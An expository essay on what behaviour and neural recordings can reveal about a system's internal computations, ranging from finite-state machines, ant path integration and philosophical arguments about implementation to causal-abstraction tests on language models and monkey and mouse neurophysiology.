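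The smallest machine that produces a given behaviour is unique, except for the names of its states. Suppose some further inputs would produce different outputs after the input history "1" than after "1, 1". The two histories must then leave the machine in different states, because it would respond identically from the same state. Any machine with this behaviour therefore needs at least one state for each group of histories after which the same further inputs always produce the same outputs. The smallest machine has exactly one state per group, and the behaviour also determines how these states follow one another. This assumes that the machine isn't random, always starts in the same state, and has no states that it can never reach. The belief states that Shai and colleagues looked for in artificial networks rest on a similar idea, since they keep the information about the past that matters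 for predicting the future.

Behaviour therefore proves something about the inside of a machine, and even about the brain of the person in the dark room. If someone who imagined an elephant with a trunk would later answer "what did you picture?" differently from someone who imagined one with a snake, their brains must have been in different states between imagining and answering. But behaviour doesn't show what those states were like, and it can't distinguish two thoughts if the difference between them could never affect what the person does.

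Uttal (1990), in *On some two-way barriers between models and mechanisms*, drew on automata theory and several other fields to argue that a model may describe a cognitive process well but can't, even in principle, explain it in terms of its underlying parts. Moore's theorem doesn't support a conclusion this strong, because it applies only to experimenters limited to observing a machine's inputs and outputs.

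### An ant's distance from its nest

*Formalising the role of behaviour in neuroscience* (Piantadosi and Gallistel, 2024) makes the most ambitious case for learning about the brain from behaviour. It sets out simple conditions under which an ant's ability to tell how far it is from its nest would logically imply that the ant has neural structures isomorphic to the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on).

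Two structures are isomorphic if you can pair up their elements one to one so that whatever happens in one structure matches what happens in the other. With Roman and Arabic numerals, for example, V pairs with 5, II with 2 and VII with 7, and adding V and II gives VII just as adding 5 and 2 gives 7.

We might argue about the ant by comparing futures, as Moore did. The conditions below are a simplified illustration, not Piantadosi and Gallistel's own. Suppose an ant walks away from its nest along a straight, featureless channel in steps of equal length. Whenever an experimenter stops it, it turns round, walks back the same number of steps and searches for the nest.

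After five steps out, the ant will walk five steps back, and after six it will walk six. Its internal state must therefore be different after five steps than after six, and the same goes for any other two numbers. Each outward step moves it from one state to the next. Outward steps never return it to the starting state, and two different states never lead to the same next state. Since it can reach every state from the start by adding steps, the states have the structure of the natural numbers.

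This depends on strong assumptions. If the nest had a smell that faded with distance, the ant could use the smell instead of an internal record. If the ant could manage only a thousand steps, a counter that stopped at a thousand would be enough. The ant's state may also vary in ways that don't affect its return, as with the marble machine's hidden toggle. In that case many neural states correspond to one number, and the isomorphism holds only after merging those states.

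### Path integration

Real ants don't walk in straight lines. They wander about looking for food and then head more or less directly home. Many animals can do this by path integration, which means keeping a running estimate of where they are from their own movements. *Representation Learning* (2019) compares it to walking through your living room at night. If you know where you started, you can add up your movements to work out where you are:

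*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + Δ*x*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is your position at step *t* and Δ*x*ₜ is the distance and direction of your latest movement.

Piantadosi and Gallistel argue that an organism that can search for its nest in the correct place must have representational structures isomorphic to two-dimensional coordinates under addition. We can extend the reasoning about the channel to see why this is plausible. An ant that has walked 3 metres east and then 4 metres north needs to make the same journey home as one that walked 4 metres north and then 3 metres east, while an ant that ends up anywhere else needs a different journey. So after merging, there is one state for each place, and each movement changes the state as adding that movement changes a pair of coordinates. As with purchases in Marr's cash register, the order of the movements doesn't matter, and a movement and its reverse cancel out, like an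 item and its return.

The argument from path integration requires much more than pairing the neurons in one snapshot of an ant's brain with places on a map. The same pairing has to work after every movement and predict where the ant will search. A match in a single snapshot would mean little, because a sufficiently patient researcher could find an isomorphism between almost any two patterns, as *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* warns. *Situated Neural Representations* similarly says that a structural representation needs more than a partial match with its target. It must also be able to guide behaviour towards the target, including when no signals are arriving from it. An ant returning to a nest it can't see seems to meet that requirement.

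### Different codes for the same place

Even if Piantadosi and Gallistel are right, an animal could store a pair of coordinates in many ways. *Which coordinate system for modelling path integration?* (Vickerstaff and Cheung, 2012) compares four that researchers have used in models of animals. Suppose an ant is 3 metres east and 4 metres north of its nest and is facing north.

| Coordinate system | What it records | Values for this ant |
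|---|---|---|
| Geocentric Cartesian | Distance east and north of the nest | 3 m, 4 m |
| Geocentric polar | Distance and direction from the nest | 5 m, 53° north of east |
| Egocentric Cartesian | How far the nest is ahead and to the left | −4 m, 3 m |
| Egocentric polar | Distance and direction to the nest, relative to the ant's body | 5 m, 143° to the left |

You can convert any row into any other if you know the ant's heading, so all four can guide the ant home equally well. But they would require different processing, because when the ant turns on the spot, both egocentric records have to change while both geocentric ones stay the same.

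The neural models that Vickerstaff and Cheung review vary even more. In one by Hartmann and Wehner, the distance depends on how far activity has spread along a chain of neurons, and the direction depends on which part of a ring of neurons is active. Wittmann and Schwegler used a wave of activity across an array of neurons, where the height of the wave gives the distance and its position gives the direction.

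A model by Kim and Hallam has redundant states like those of the four-state machine. Each of its neurons adds up the distance travelled in one direction and subtracts nothing when the animal goes the opposite way. If an ant walks 10 metres east and 10 metres back, the neurons for east and west will both be active, whereas in an ant that never left the nest neither will be. Both ants are at home, and the model's estimate puts them there, so nobody could tell from where they search that their internal states differ.

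Behaviour alone can't identify the neurons or the code behind it. Krakauer and colleagues point out that different circuits can produce the same behaviour. preLights' *Can the insect path integration memory be a bump attractor* describes the neural basis of path integration in ants as an open problem. It presents one model, which would store the ant's position as a patch of activity in a network, as attractive but ultimately unlikely.

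Knowing the structure still helps researchers choose what to look for. Gallistel (2017) makes this point in *The Coding Question* about animals that learn how long after a signal something will happen. The physical change that stores the interval is unknown, but Gallistel argues that researchers can make inferences about the code, and that without those inferences they would have "no idea what to look for". In the ant's case, a proposed memory has to store at least two independent quantities and update them with each movement, which rules out a memory that stores only distance.

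### The look-up table

A thought experiment in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* seems to threaten any inference from behaviour to internal structure. Block imagines a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation because its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that people could type in that time. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. It repeats this after every reply. Block concludes that the machine could converse as well as a person but has "the intelligence of a toaster".

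One could design an ant on the same principle. It would store every possible outward journey along with the right way home from each, instead of adding up its movements. It might seem that such an ant would behave correctly without containing anything like coordinates.

But in a sense the list does contain them. Every outward journey has its own entry, so the ant has a separate state for each journey. Journeys that end at the same place call for the same behaviour after any further movements, so they can be merged. This leaves one state for each place, with movements connecting the states just as addition would. The look-up table is a very redundant version of the machine that adds, so it doesn't refute the mathematical argument, but it does show how little we can learn about the mechanism from the conclusion. Most people would hesitate to say that an ant with a list of journeys is doing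 addition, even though its merged states have exactly the right structure.

The table is also very large. If the ant can take one-metre steps north, south, east or west, there are over a million possible journeys of ten steps, but they end at only 121 different places. For a hundred steps, there are about 10⁶⁰ journeys and 10,201 places. Block considers a similar objection to the conversation machine, which might need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That reply is fair for his purposes, but size does matter to someone who wants to know what is inside an actual ant.

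Piantadosi and Gallistel look for the simplest mathematical description that predicts behaviour as well as possible. They suggest then asking which neural structures are physically plausible, given constraints such as energy use and how much information a structure can hold. These constraints rule out the giant table, but they come from physics and biology, so the case against the table no longer rests on behaviour alone.

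Requiring the ant to cope with journeys of any length would also exclude the table, since a finite list must end somewhere, but real ants would fail that test too. Block discusses the same argument for conversation. Saying that people could converse indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died assumes that they have a language mechanism separate from memory and boredom. Similarly, saying that an ant could find its way home from any distance if it had more energy and memory is a claim about how the ant works inside. That claim may be reasonable, but it needs its own evidence.

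### Finite data and imperfect ants

No experimenter can test every possible sequence of inputs. Suppose we change one entry in the table for the four-state machine, so that a 1 in state D leaves the machine in D instead of taking it back to A. The new machine gives the right answer for every sequence of up to three inputs, but it fails on "1, 1, 1, 1", where it shows "odd" instead of "even". An experimenter who stopped after three inputs would think that the machine tracked whether the number of 1s was even or odd.

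A finite set of tests can prove that a machine tracks even and odd correctly only if we know the maximum number of states it could have. For a machine with at most four states, it is enough to try all sixteen sequences of four inputs, resetting the machine before each. For a machine with at most ten states, the same check takes 1,024 sequences of ten inputs. Without a limit on the number of states, the machine could still fail on a longer sequence than any tested. Nobody has a useful limit for an ant's brain.

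Researchers can still look for the most informative failures, as *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) does for artificial networks that generate sequences. When two sequences lead to the same state of the world, the test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. When they lead to different states, it checks whether the network finds the shortest continuations that are possible after one but not the other. Two different states can share many continuations, so a network might do well on most of them while missing the difference.

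Simple models can also account for behaviour that seems to require a more elaborate structure. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, modelled insect navigation using path integration and separate memories for landmarks, with no internal map. Researchers often assume that an animal needs such a map to take a shortcut it has never walked before, but the shortcut alone does not prove that the animal has one.

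When Müller and Wehner made desert ants walk through L-shaped channels, the ants consistently headed home in slightly the wrong direction. One possible explanation is "leaky" integration, in which the running total fades as the ant walks. Suppose the total loses a tenth of its value on each leg, ignoring any fading of the newest leg. An ant that walks 10 metres east and then 10 metres north will have a record of 9 metres east and 10 metres north. If it walks north first, the record will be 10 metres east and 9 metres north. With leaky integration, the order of the legs affects the record, so the ant can't be updating it by ordinary addition. Piantadosi and Gallistel's conclusion about coordinates under addition applies to an ant that searches in the correct place, but an ant with a leaky memory would need a different description.

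We can infer something from these errors about the rule that updates the record, but not which coordinates the ant uses. Merkle and colleagues found that leaky integration with egocentric Cartesian coordinates fitted the ants' errors well, but Vickerstaff and Cheung showed that leaky integration produces exactly the same errors in all four coordinate systems. Even the absence of errors doesn't rule out a leak. Vickerstaff and Di Paolo artificially evolved a network with a leaky memory that compensated for the leak and so made no systematic errors. When they switched the compensation off, the network's errors closely resembled those of desert ants.

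Vickerstaff and Cheung conclude that working out the computational structure from behaviour alone will be difficult or impossible, at least without analysing random errors. These errors might help because the same amount of noise can have different effects in different codes. In polar coordinates, for instance, a small error in the stored angle matters more when an ant is far from home.

Another problem with polar coordinates is that the record would have to jump whenever an ant passes over the point it takes to be home, because its direction from home flips by 180 degrees. Searching ants pass over that point repeatedly. Egocentric coordinates have a different problem, since every turn changes the record, and the change is larger the farther the ant is from home. If large changes use energy or introduce errors, an ant with an egocentric record should avoid turning when it is far away. Desert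 ants don't seem to. They follow winding paths even far from the nest, and one species can turn at up to 4,000 degrees per second, although researchers measured that speed while the ants were searching for the nest, where turning would matter least. The winding paths are modest evidence for a geocentric code, provided that large changes to the record do use energy or introduce errors.

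## When a physical system counts as carrying out a computation

An experimenter who could record every neuron in an ant wouldn't have to infer its internal states from how it walks, but would still have to decide which neural states correspond to which coordinates. Some philosophers have argued that if this mapping can be chosen freely, any computation can be found in any object.

### Rocks, walls and adders

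The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this argument in a 1988 book. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) illustrates it with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Call its states in the seven successive minutes *s*₁ to *s*₇. Now take a machine that only alternates between two states, A and B. Define A as "*s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇" and B as "*s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆". The rock then goes through ABABABA, just as the machine would. You could match the rock to any other machine without inputs by assigning the states the machine goes through, in order, to the rock's states.

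Putnam argued that if running the right program were enough to have a mind, a rock would have a mind. He took this as a reason to reject computation as a foundation for the theory of mind.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He attributed this to the way we define computers. A carburettor is defined by the physical effect it produces, so nobody can make one out of pigeons, but anything can be a computer if someone can treat its states as 0s and 1s. Searle accepted that a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection was that 0s and 1s, unlike physical features such as mass, exist only for someone who interprets the object that way.

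Shai raised a similar problem in *Pondering computation in the real world* with his half adder, the circuit with two switches and two lights. Suppose you swap the meanings of the lights, so that the ones light stands for two and the twos light for one. The circuit then gives 2 with one switch on and 1 with both on. Nothing in the circuit has changed, but it no longer adds. Shai concluded that the computation can't depend on the circuit's physical behaviour alone.

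One reader replied that the link between lights and numbers is arbitrary, so the circuit does the same calculation either way. Another reader thought that the circuit's states depend on one another in the same reliable way whether or not anyone is looking, and that what the lights represent depends on how people use the result. Shai liked this distinction but wanted a formal version of it.

The adder is a much milder case than the rock, because whichever meanings you choose for its lights, you can choose them in advance and they work for every setting of the switches. You can label the rock's states only after working out what the machine will do, so the labels just record what you already worked out.

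### States that did not occur

Chalmers replies to Putnam that a machine is defined by the states it would have gone through given other inputs, as well as those it happens to go through. Take the machine from the previous section that tracks whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Suppose someone reads out 1, 0, 1, 1 next to a digital clock, which shows 12:01 after the first digit and 12:04 after the last. The machine would go through odd, odd, even, odd. If you label 12:03 "even" and the other three times "odd", the clock matches the machine at every step. But if the second digit had been 1, the machine would have moved to "even", while the clock would still have shown 12:02, which you labelled "odd".

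Chalmers therefore requires every transition in a machine's table to hold for a system that implements it, including transitions that never occur. If the system were in a given state and received a given input, it would have to move reliably to the right next state. Putnam's rock fails the reliability requirement too, because slightly different surroundings might have put it in a different state.

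Chalmers then repaired part of Putnam's argument by supposing that the rock has a reliable clock and a dial, meaning any part that stays wherever it is set. The unused dial positions provide spare states, which can be assigned to the transitions that didn't occur. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every machine that takes no inputs. Chalmers concluded that such machines have too little structure to describe a mind.

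A simple device can count as running a complex program even when the program takes inputs, though this is harder to arrange than when it takes none. A system with a dial and a record of all its inputs implements every machine with the same input-output behaviour. For example, a program might work out whether each number it receives is prime, then output 0 whatever the answer. A device that just outputs 0 and keeps a list of its inputs would count as running that program.

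Chalmers's solution was to require the system to have separate parts that interact in the right way. In the marble machine, each toggle in the algorithm would need its own physical region, and the transitions would have to be right for every combination of toggle positions, including any you set by hand. It wouldn't be enough for each overall setting of the toggles to lead to the right next setting. A fake would have to store a record of the whole system in each part. With three parts, the records would triple in length at every step, making them about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer after 100 steps. No physical system could store records that long, although Chalmers would have liked to exclude such fakes in principle as well. He also worried that requiring separate regions might be too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory.

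This version can apply to a person in a dark room who is imagining an elephant. There is no input to vary, but we can still ask what the rest of the brain would do if one neuron were in a different state.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, responds with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the *trace* of a machine running a program, meaning the states the machine actually goes through. Chalmers had already said that Putnam's construction captures a trace. Bishop and Chalmers disagree about whether the states that didn't occur matter. Those states may or may not matter to whether a system has a mind, but they matter to an explanation of how it works, which should also cover what the system would have done with a different input.

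### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement testable. Researchers have used it to analyse weather patterns, human brains and artificial networks, according to *Causal Abstraction* (2023). *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes using it to define when a system implements a computation.

You start by writing the algorithm as a set of variables, each with a rule for working out its value from earlier variables. You describe the network in the same way, with the activity of each unit depending on earlier units. You then choose a mapping from states of the network to values of the algorithm's variables. Finally, you make a change inside the network, make the corresponding change in the algorithm, and see whether the results still match:

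*τ*(Run(*L* after change *i*)) = Run(*H* after change *ω*(*i*)).

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *τ* translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and *ω* translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm.

The usual change is an *interchange intervention*, which sets part of a network to the state that part would have had with a different input. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and somebody claims that it adds the first two, stores the result *S*, and then adds the third.

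| | Stored sum *S* | Third number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run on (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Run on (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Run on (1, 2, 3) with *S* from (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 3 | 12 |

If the claim is right, the network should output 12 in the last row. The algorithm gives 12 when *S* is 9 and the third number is 3, although 12 is the wrong answer for either input. If the state you inserted has no effect on the output, the network will still output 6, even if a decoder could read the sum from that state perfectly.

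One pair of inputs isn't enough. A network that stored the sum of the *last* two numbers would also output 12 here, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. With (4, 5, 10) as the second input, a network that stores the sum of the first two should still output 12, but one that stores the sum of the last two should output 16. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

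A single unit also rarely stores the variable. Suppose the *average* of two units is *S*, and the first unit minus the second is four times the third number. The units are at 9 and −3 for (1, 2, 3) and at 21 and −3 for (4, 5, 6). The output is three-quarters of the first unit plus a quarter of the second. Copying only the first unit from the (4, 5, 6) run into the (1, 2, 3) run changes the output from 6 to 15, and copying only the second leaves it at 6. A proper test of the claim changes the average from 3 to 9 and keeps the difference at 12, which puts the units at 15 and 3 and makes the output 12.

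Something similar happened with a real network that judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, such as both pairs matching. Researchers couldn't find the intermediate judgements in any particular set of units, but found them after rotating the space of the units' activity, as taking the average and the difference does in the example. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow this kind of translation before the match, and say that whether a system implements a computation always depends on which translations we allow.

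Their definition doesn't settle what the half adder's lights mean. Both readings satisfy it, because each correctly predicts the result of every switch setting. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings and ask what the states in between represent. That is reasonable for a network that adds numbers, but it doesn't explain what makes brain activity in a person with closed eyes a thought about a cat.

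### Too many matches

Putnam's problem returns if there is no limit on how an algorithm's states may be mapped to a network's. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, without such a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets a few conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as all strings of text are. No two inputs may leave a layer in the same state, and every layer must have some state that leads to each possible output. The network must also solve the task and be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Roughly, the network's state then identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute what the algorithm would do and select a network state that produces the same output.

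The team also tried this on Pythia, a family of language models. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. If a model follows this algorithm, it should answer "Kristi" when researchers replace the variable's value with one from a sentence that names the giver first. With a complicated non-linear mapping, the models' answers matched the algorithm's perfectly, even in models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The mapping also worked in small models that failed to learn the task after full training.

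A random network doesn't contain a procedure for working out who received a mango, so the mapping itself must have learned the task, using the network mainly as a record of the sentence. The mapping failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names it hadn't seen in training.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", the rule that turns on the half adder's ones light. There are several ways to compute it, such as checking that at least one switch is on but not both, or checking for either "first on, second off" or the reverse. These methods use different intermediate results, so it makes sense to ask which one the network uses.

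The team first looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone. It found 85, and each could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. The team then started from two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for them in the network. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

These totals slightly overstate the problem, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm and differ only in where they place it. Someone who mainly wants to know the algorithm could accept uncertainty about its location, but not perfect matches for two different algorithms.

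The task was also very simple, with only four basic inputs to distinguish one algorithm from another. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decrease levelled off after four gates. But enlarging the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could do those layers' job.

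### Which mappings to allow

The most common restriction allows only linear mappings, which multiply each unit's activity by a fixed weight and add up the results, as in averaging two units. Geiger and colleagues find this restriction plausible because later parts of a brain or network can easily read such a sum. In the Pythia experiments, the success of linear mappings also followed the model's performance more closely as it learned. However, some small networks store sequences non-linearly. The direction of their activity encodes each symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position, so a linear test could miss what they do.

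*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear mappings can also find computations that aren't there. In a simplified example, a language model correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. It writes "is" when its verb unit is negative and "are" when that unit is positive. The verb unit is at −1 for both "the man" and "the woman". A second unit, the gender unit, is at −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman" but has no effect on anything, so the model doesn't choose the verb by gender. An experimenter could describe the two units by (1) the gender unit and (2) the verb unit minus three times the gender unit. For "the man", these values are −1 and 2. If the experimenter changes the first value to 1, as for "the woman", and keeps the second at 2, the verb unit has to move to 5 and the model writes "are". Gender then appears to determine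 the verb, but only because the mapping linked the two units.

The team found such a link in a real Pythia model, and then a more worrying case in Llama 3.1-8B, a larger language model that can add two-digit numbers. Researchers had sensibly suggested that the model keeps track of whether to carry a one. If so, inserting "no carry" from another sum while it adds 27 and 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this effect reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping could. When the team removed the two dimensions of activity that the mapping used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Even if other parts of the model partly made up for the loss, it seems unlikely that the model normally relied on those dimensions to carry.

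Another possible restriction is to require a simple mapping, and the mapping for the random Pythia models was very complex. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a better match justifies. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject an explanation because it uses one more unit than its rival, and in their experiments simplicity didn't single out one explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that a shorter description, such as a zipped file, isn't always easier to understand.

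Geiger and colleagues put more weight on generalisation. They accept that even a contorted mapping shows that a system implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because it tells you exactly how to control the system. They compare Sutter and colleagues' theorem to Piantadosi and Gallistel's argument about the ant, since both guarantee that a structure exists without restricting the mapping that reveals it. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new situations. If a child judges whether two pairs of shapes or faces show the same relation by labelling each pair "same" or "different" and comparing the labels, the child should also be able to do this with pairs of arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. For the adding network, you could choose the mapping using numbers below 100 and test it on larger ones.

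A test like this would have ruled out the mapping for the random Pythia models, which failed on new names. But generalisation is a limited test. The mappings in *Parasite Features* worked on examples held back from training because those examples had the same misleading geometry. The carry result came into doubt only after a different check, which removed the dimensions to see whether the model still worked.

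Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and perhaps between tasks. Neuroscientists usually fit linear mappings between recorded activity and the variables in a model, and critics have called these mappings both too permissive and too restrictive.

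## Recordings of activity that tracks a task

Researchers have to find candidate neural activity before they can match an algorithm's variables to it. They usually train an animal on a task, record its neurons, and look for activity that changes with something in the task. The recordings of LIP during the moving-dots task are among the best-known successes of this method.

### The moving-dots experiments

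Shadlen and Newsome (1996), in *Motion perception*, chose LIP because it receives signals from the regions that detect motion and sends signals to the regions that command eye movements. A process that converts motion signals into eye movement commands might therefore be detectable in LIP's activity.

Shadlen and Newsome looked for LIP cells that kept firing while a monkey waited to move its eyes. A light flashed off to the side, and the monkey had to wait, sometimes for several seconds, before looking at where the light had been. Some cells fired throughout the wait, but only if the light had appeared in a certain part of the visual field, the cell's response field. For each of these cells, the researchers put one of the two choice targets inside the response field and the other well outside it. The monkey then watched the dots for two seconds, waited another half a second to a second, and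 looked at a target.

The cells fired more when the monkey was going to choose the target in their response field. For some cells, an experimenter could usually predict the choice just by listening to the spikes through a loudspeaker. Shadlen and Newsome had picked cells that fire before eye movements to the response field, so this result is unsurprising. They still had to show that the activity was more than a response to the dots or a command to the eyes.

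When all the dots moved at random, the display favoured neither target, but the firing still predicted the choice. A response to the dots couldn't explain that. The firing also predicted the choice sooner and more reliably when the motion was strong, whereas a command to the eyes should have been the same at every strength, since the eyes had to make the same movement. The firing predicted the choice less well when the monkey was wrong. With 6.4% of the dots moving together, the average firing of 47 cells separated the two targets less clearly on the monkeys' 587 mistakes than on their 1,239 correct choices.

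Shadlen and Newsome compared this activity to a jury's deliberation between the evidence and the verdict. They added that activity in LIP might only reflect a decision made elsewhere, and that they hadn't tested whether it contributed to the choice. The 47 cells were also a selected group, since all had already shown some predictive activity.

Another limitation was that the monkey had to keep watching for two seconds even if it decided in the first 300 milliseconds, so nobody could tell which activity came before the decision and which came after. Roitman and Shadlen dealt with this in their 2002 experiment by letting the monkeys respond when ready. No reward arrived until at least 0.8 seconds after the dots appeared (1.2 seconds for one of the monkeys), so answering faster than that did not bring the reward sooner, but the monkeys still answered in about 0.4 seconds when the motion was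 strong.

About 90 milliseconds after the dots appeared, the average firing rate dipped and recovered in the same way on every kind of trial. After that, it depended on the motion. When the monkey was going to choose the target in the response field, the rate rose at about 22 spikes per second per second with random motion and about 89 with the strongest motion. Just before the eyes moved, it reached about 69 spikes per second at every motion strength. When the monkey was going to choose the other target, the rate fell and didn't reach a common level.

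The common level fits the idea of a bound that ends the decision. But strong motion might speed up both the rise in firing and the response without the firing contributing to the response. Roitman and Shadlen therefore compared trials with the same motion strength. With 6.4% of the dots moving together, the firing rate rose by 53 spikes per second each second on the half of trials with faster responses, and by 34 on the slower half. The relation between firing and response time was weak on individual trials, as expected if the decision depends on many noisy cells.

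They also argued that the ramp wasn't produced by averaging sudden jumps across trials. On trials that lasted 0.7 to 1 second, average firing was already rising between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds after the dots appeared. This rules out jumps that always come just before the eye movement, but not jumps that come at different times on different trials, which Latimer and colleagues later tested for.

### Adding evidence up to a bound

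A coin-tossing version of the accumulation model shows why it appeals to researchers. Suppose the total goes up by 1 whenever the motion signals favour the correct direction and down by 1 whenever they favour the wrong one. The monkey chooses when the total reaches *B* or −*B*. If each step favours the correct direction with probability *p*, the chance of a correct choice is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᴮ).

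| Chance that a step favours the correct direction | Bound | Correct choices | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 50% | 9.0 |
| 60% | 3 | 77% | 8.1 |
| 80% | 3 | 98% | 4.8 |
| 60% | 5 | 88% | 19.2 |

If the bound stays the same, stronger motion makes choices faster and more accurate, as it did for the monkeys. A higher bound makes choices slower and more accurate. One mechanism therefore explains both the speed and the accuracy of choices, which could have needed separate explanations.

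The bound also determines how sure the monkey has to be before it acts. If 60% of steps favour the correct direction, each step to the right multiplies the odds of rightward motion by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Three more steps to the right than to the left make the odds about 3.4 to 1, which is the 77% in the table.

The simplest version predicts that mistakes take as long on average as correct choices at the same motion strength, but the monkeys' mistakes tended to be slower. Either lowering the bound over time or letting the quality of the evidence vary from trial to trial would fix this. Data on choices and timing alone may not show which fix is right.

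*A Role for Neural Integrators in Perceptual Decision Making* (Mazurek, Roitman and colleagues, 2003) simulated perceptual decision-making with groups of model neurons whose spikes resembled those in the middle temporal area and LIP. In Craver's terms, this is a how-possibly model, and it does not establish whether LIP itself adds up the evidence.

### Correlates multiply

LIP activity varies with things other than evidence. Leon and Shadlen (2003) trained monkeys to plan eye movements according to how much time had passed, and found LIP neurons that tracked elapsed time. *Integration of Sensory and Reward Information during Perceptual Decision-Making* (Rorie, Gao and colleagues, 2010) studied how LIP neurons combine what the monkey sees with the reward it expects for each choice.

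In all these tasks, the monkey also had to choose where to look. *A conflict between spatial selection and evidence accumulation in area LIP* describes a location as selected in LIP when cells with response fields there fire more than other cells. On the usual interpretation of the moving-dots task, the gradual selection of a location is the formation of the decision. But a monkey that decides "right" also decides to look at the right-hand target, so the task can't separate the decision about direction from the selection of a location. In recordings of 3,566 LIP neurons, So and colleagues partly separated them. Their monkeys stopped the dots by looking at a neutral blue target, and only later looked at one of two red targets to report the direction.

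Researchers have argued about theta for much longer. This rhythm of 4 to 12 cycles per second comes from the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory and navigation. *The Theta Rhythm of the Hippocampus* counts more than 2,000 articles that mentioned theta between 1950 and 2020.

Buzsáki drew up a timeline of the behaviours that researchers had proposed as correlates of theta. The first proposal came from Buzsáki's mentor, Endre Grastyán, who studied cats and linked theta to the orienting response, in which an animal turns towards something new. Others suggested attention, perception, working memory or the matching of one stimulus with another. Cornelius Vanderwolf, who studied rats, linked theta to voluntary movement, and this became the most influential proposal for rats. The proposals were most numerous in the 1970s. Most of them concerned either taking in information or producing movement.

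A rat that hears an unfamiliar noise may turn its head, attend to the noise, compare it with what it remembers and walk over to investigate. If theta appears at the same time, it correlates with all of these, which could explain why one rhythm has attracted so many proposals. Better measurements of theta won't separate these activities, so experimenters need situations in which one occurs without the others. In REM sleep, for example, theta is strong although the animal makes hardly any voluntary movements. That counts against a simple version of Vanderwolf's proposal, but it doesn't show which of the others is right.

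### A map of the whole mouse brain

A researcher who studies only one region can't tell whether other regions carry the same signal. To find out, the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between laboratories in Europe and the United States, used the same task and equipment in 12 laboratories. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 139 mice. The team inserted probes 699 times, reached 279 brain areas, and recorded 621,733 units, some of which combined signals from several neurons. Of these, 75,708 passed strict tests for being single neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of them, from 201 regions.

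A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and a mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. The mouse got water for a correct choice, and a burst of noise and a short delay for a wrong one. For dozens of trials, the patch was four times as likely to appear on one side as on the other, and then the likelier side switched without warning. The mice were right on 81% of trials. They were right on 59% of trials with no visible patch, so they must have learned something about which side was likelier.

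| Feature of the task | Time examined | Where the team found it |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | First 0.1 seconds after it appeared | 0.5% of neurons, and no more than about 10% even in visual cortex |
| Choice of left or right | Last 0.1 seconds before the wheel moved | 4% of neurons, with some of the strongest signals in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum |
| Reward or error | First 0.2 seconds after feedback | Nearly every region |
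| Speed of the wheel | From 0.2 seconds before movement to 1 second after it began | 163 of 201 regions |

The figures for the patch are probably low partly because the team spaced its probes on a grid, and many visual neurons would have responded only to other parts of the screen. The figures also depend on the method of analysis. When Meshulam and colleagues pooled neurons from all the mice, they found that the neurons' joint activity differed between left and right patches in 104 regions. According to *Open Data In Neurophysiology*, different analyses of this laboratory's data can meaningfully change the results and how people interpret them.

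Decoding was especially likely to confuse one feature with another. Because the mice were right on 81% of trials, a region whose activity reflected only the choice would let a decoder identify the side of the patch correctly about 81% of the time. Meshulam and colleagues therefore also tested single neurons by comparing trials that differed in one feature but not in the others.

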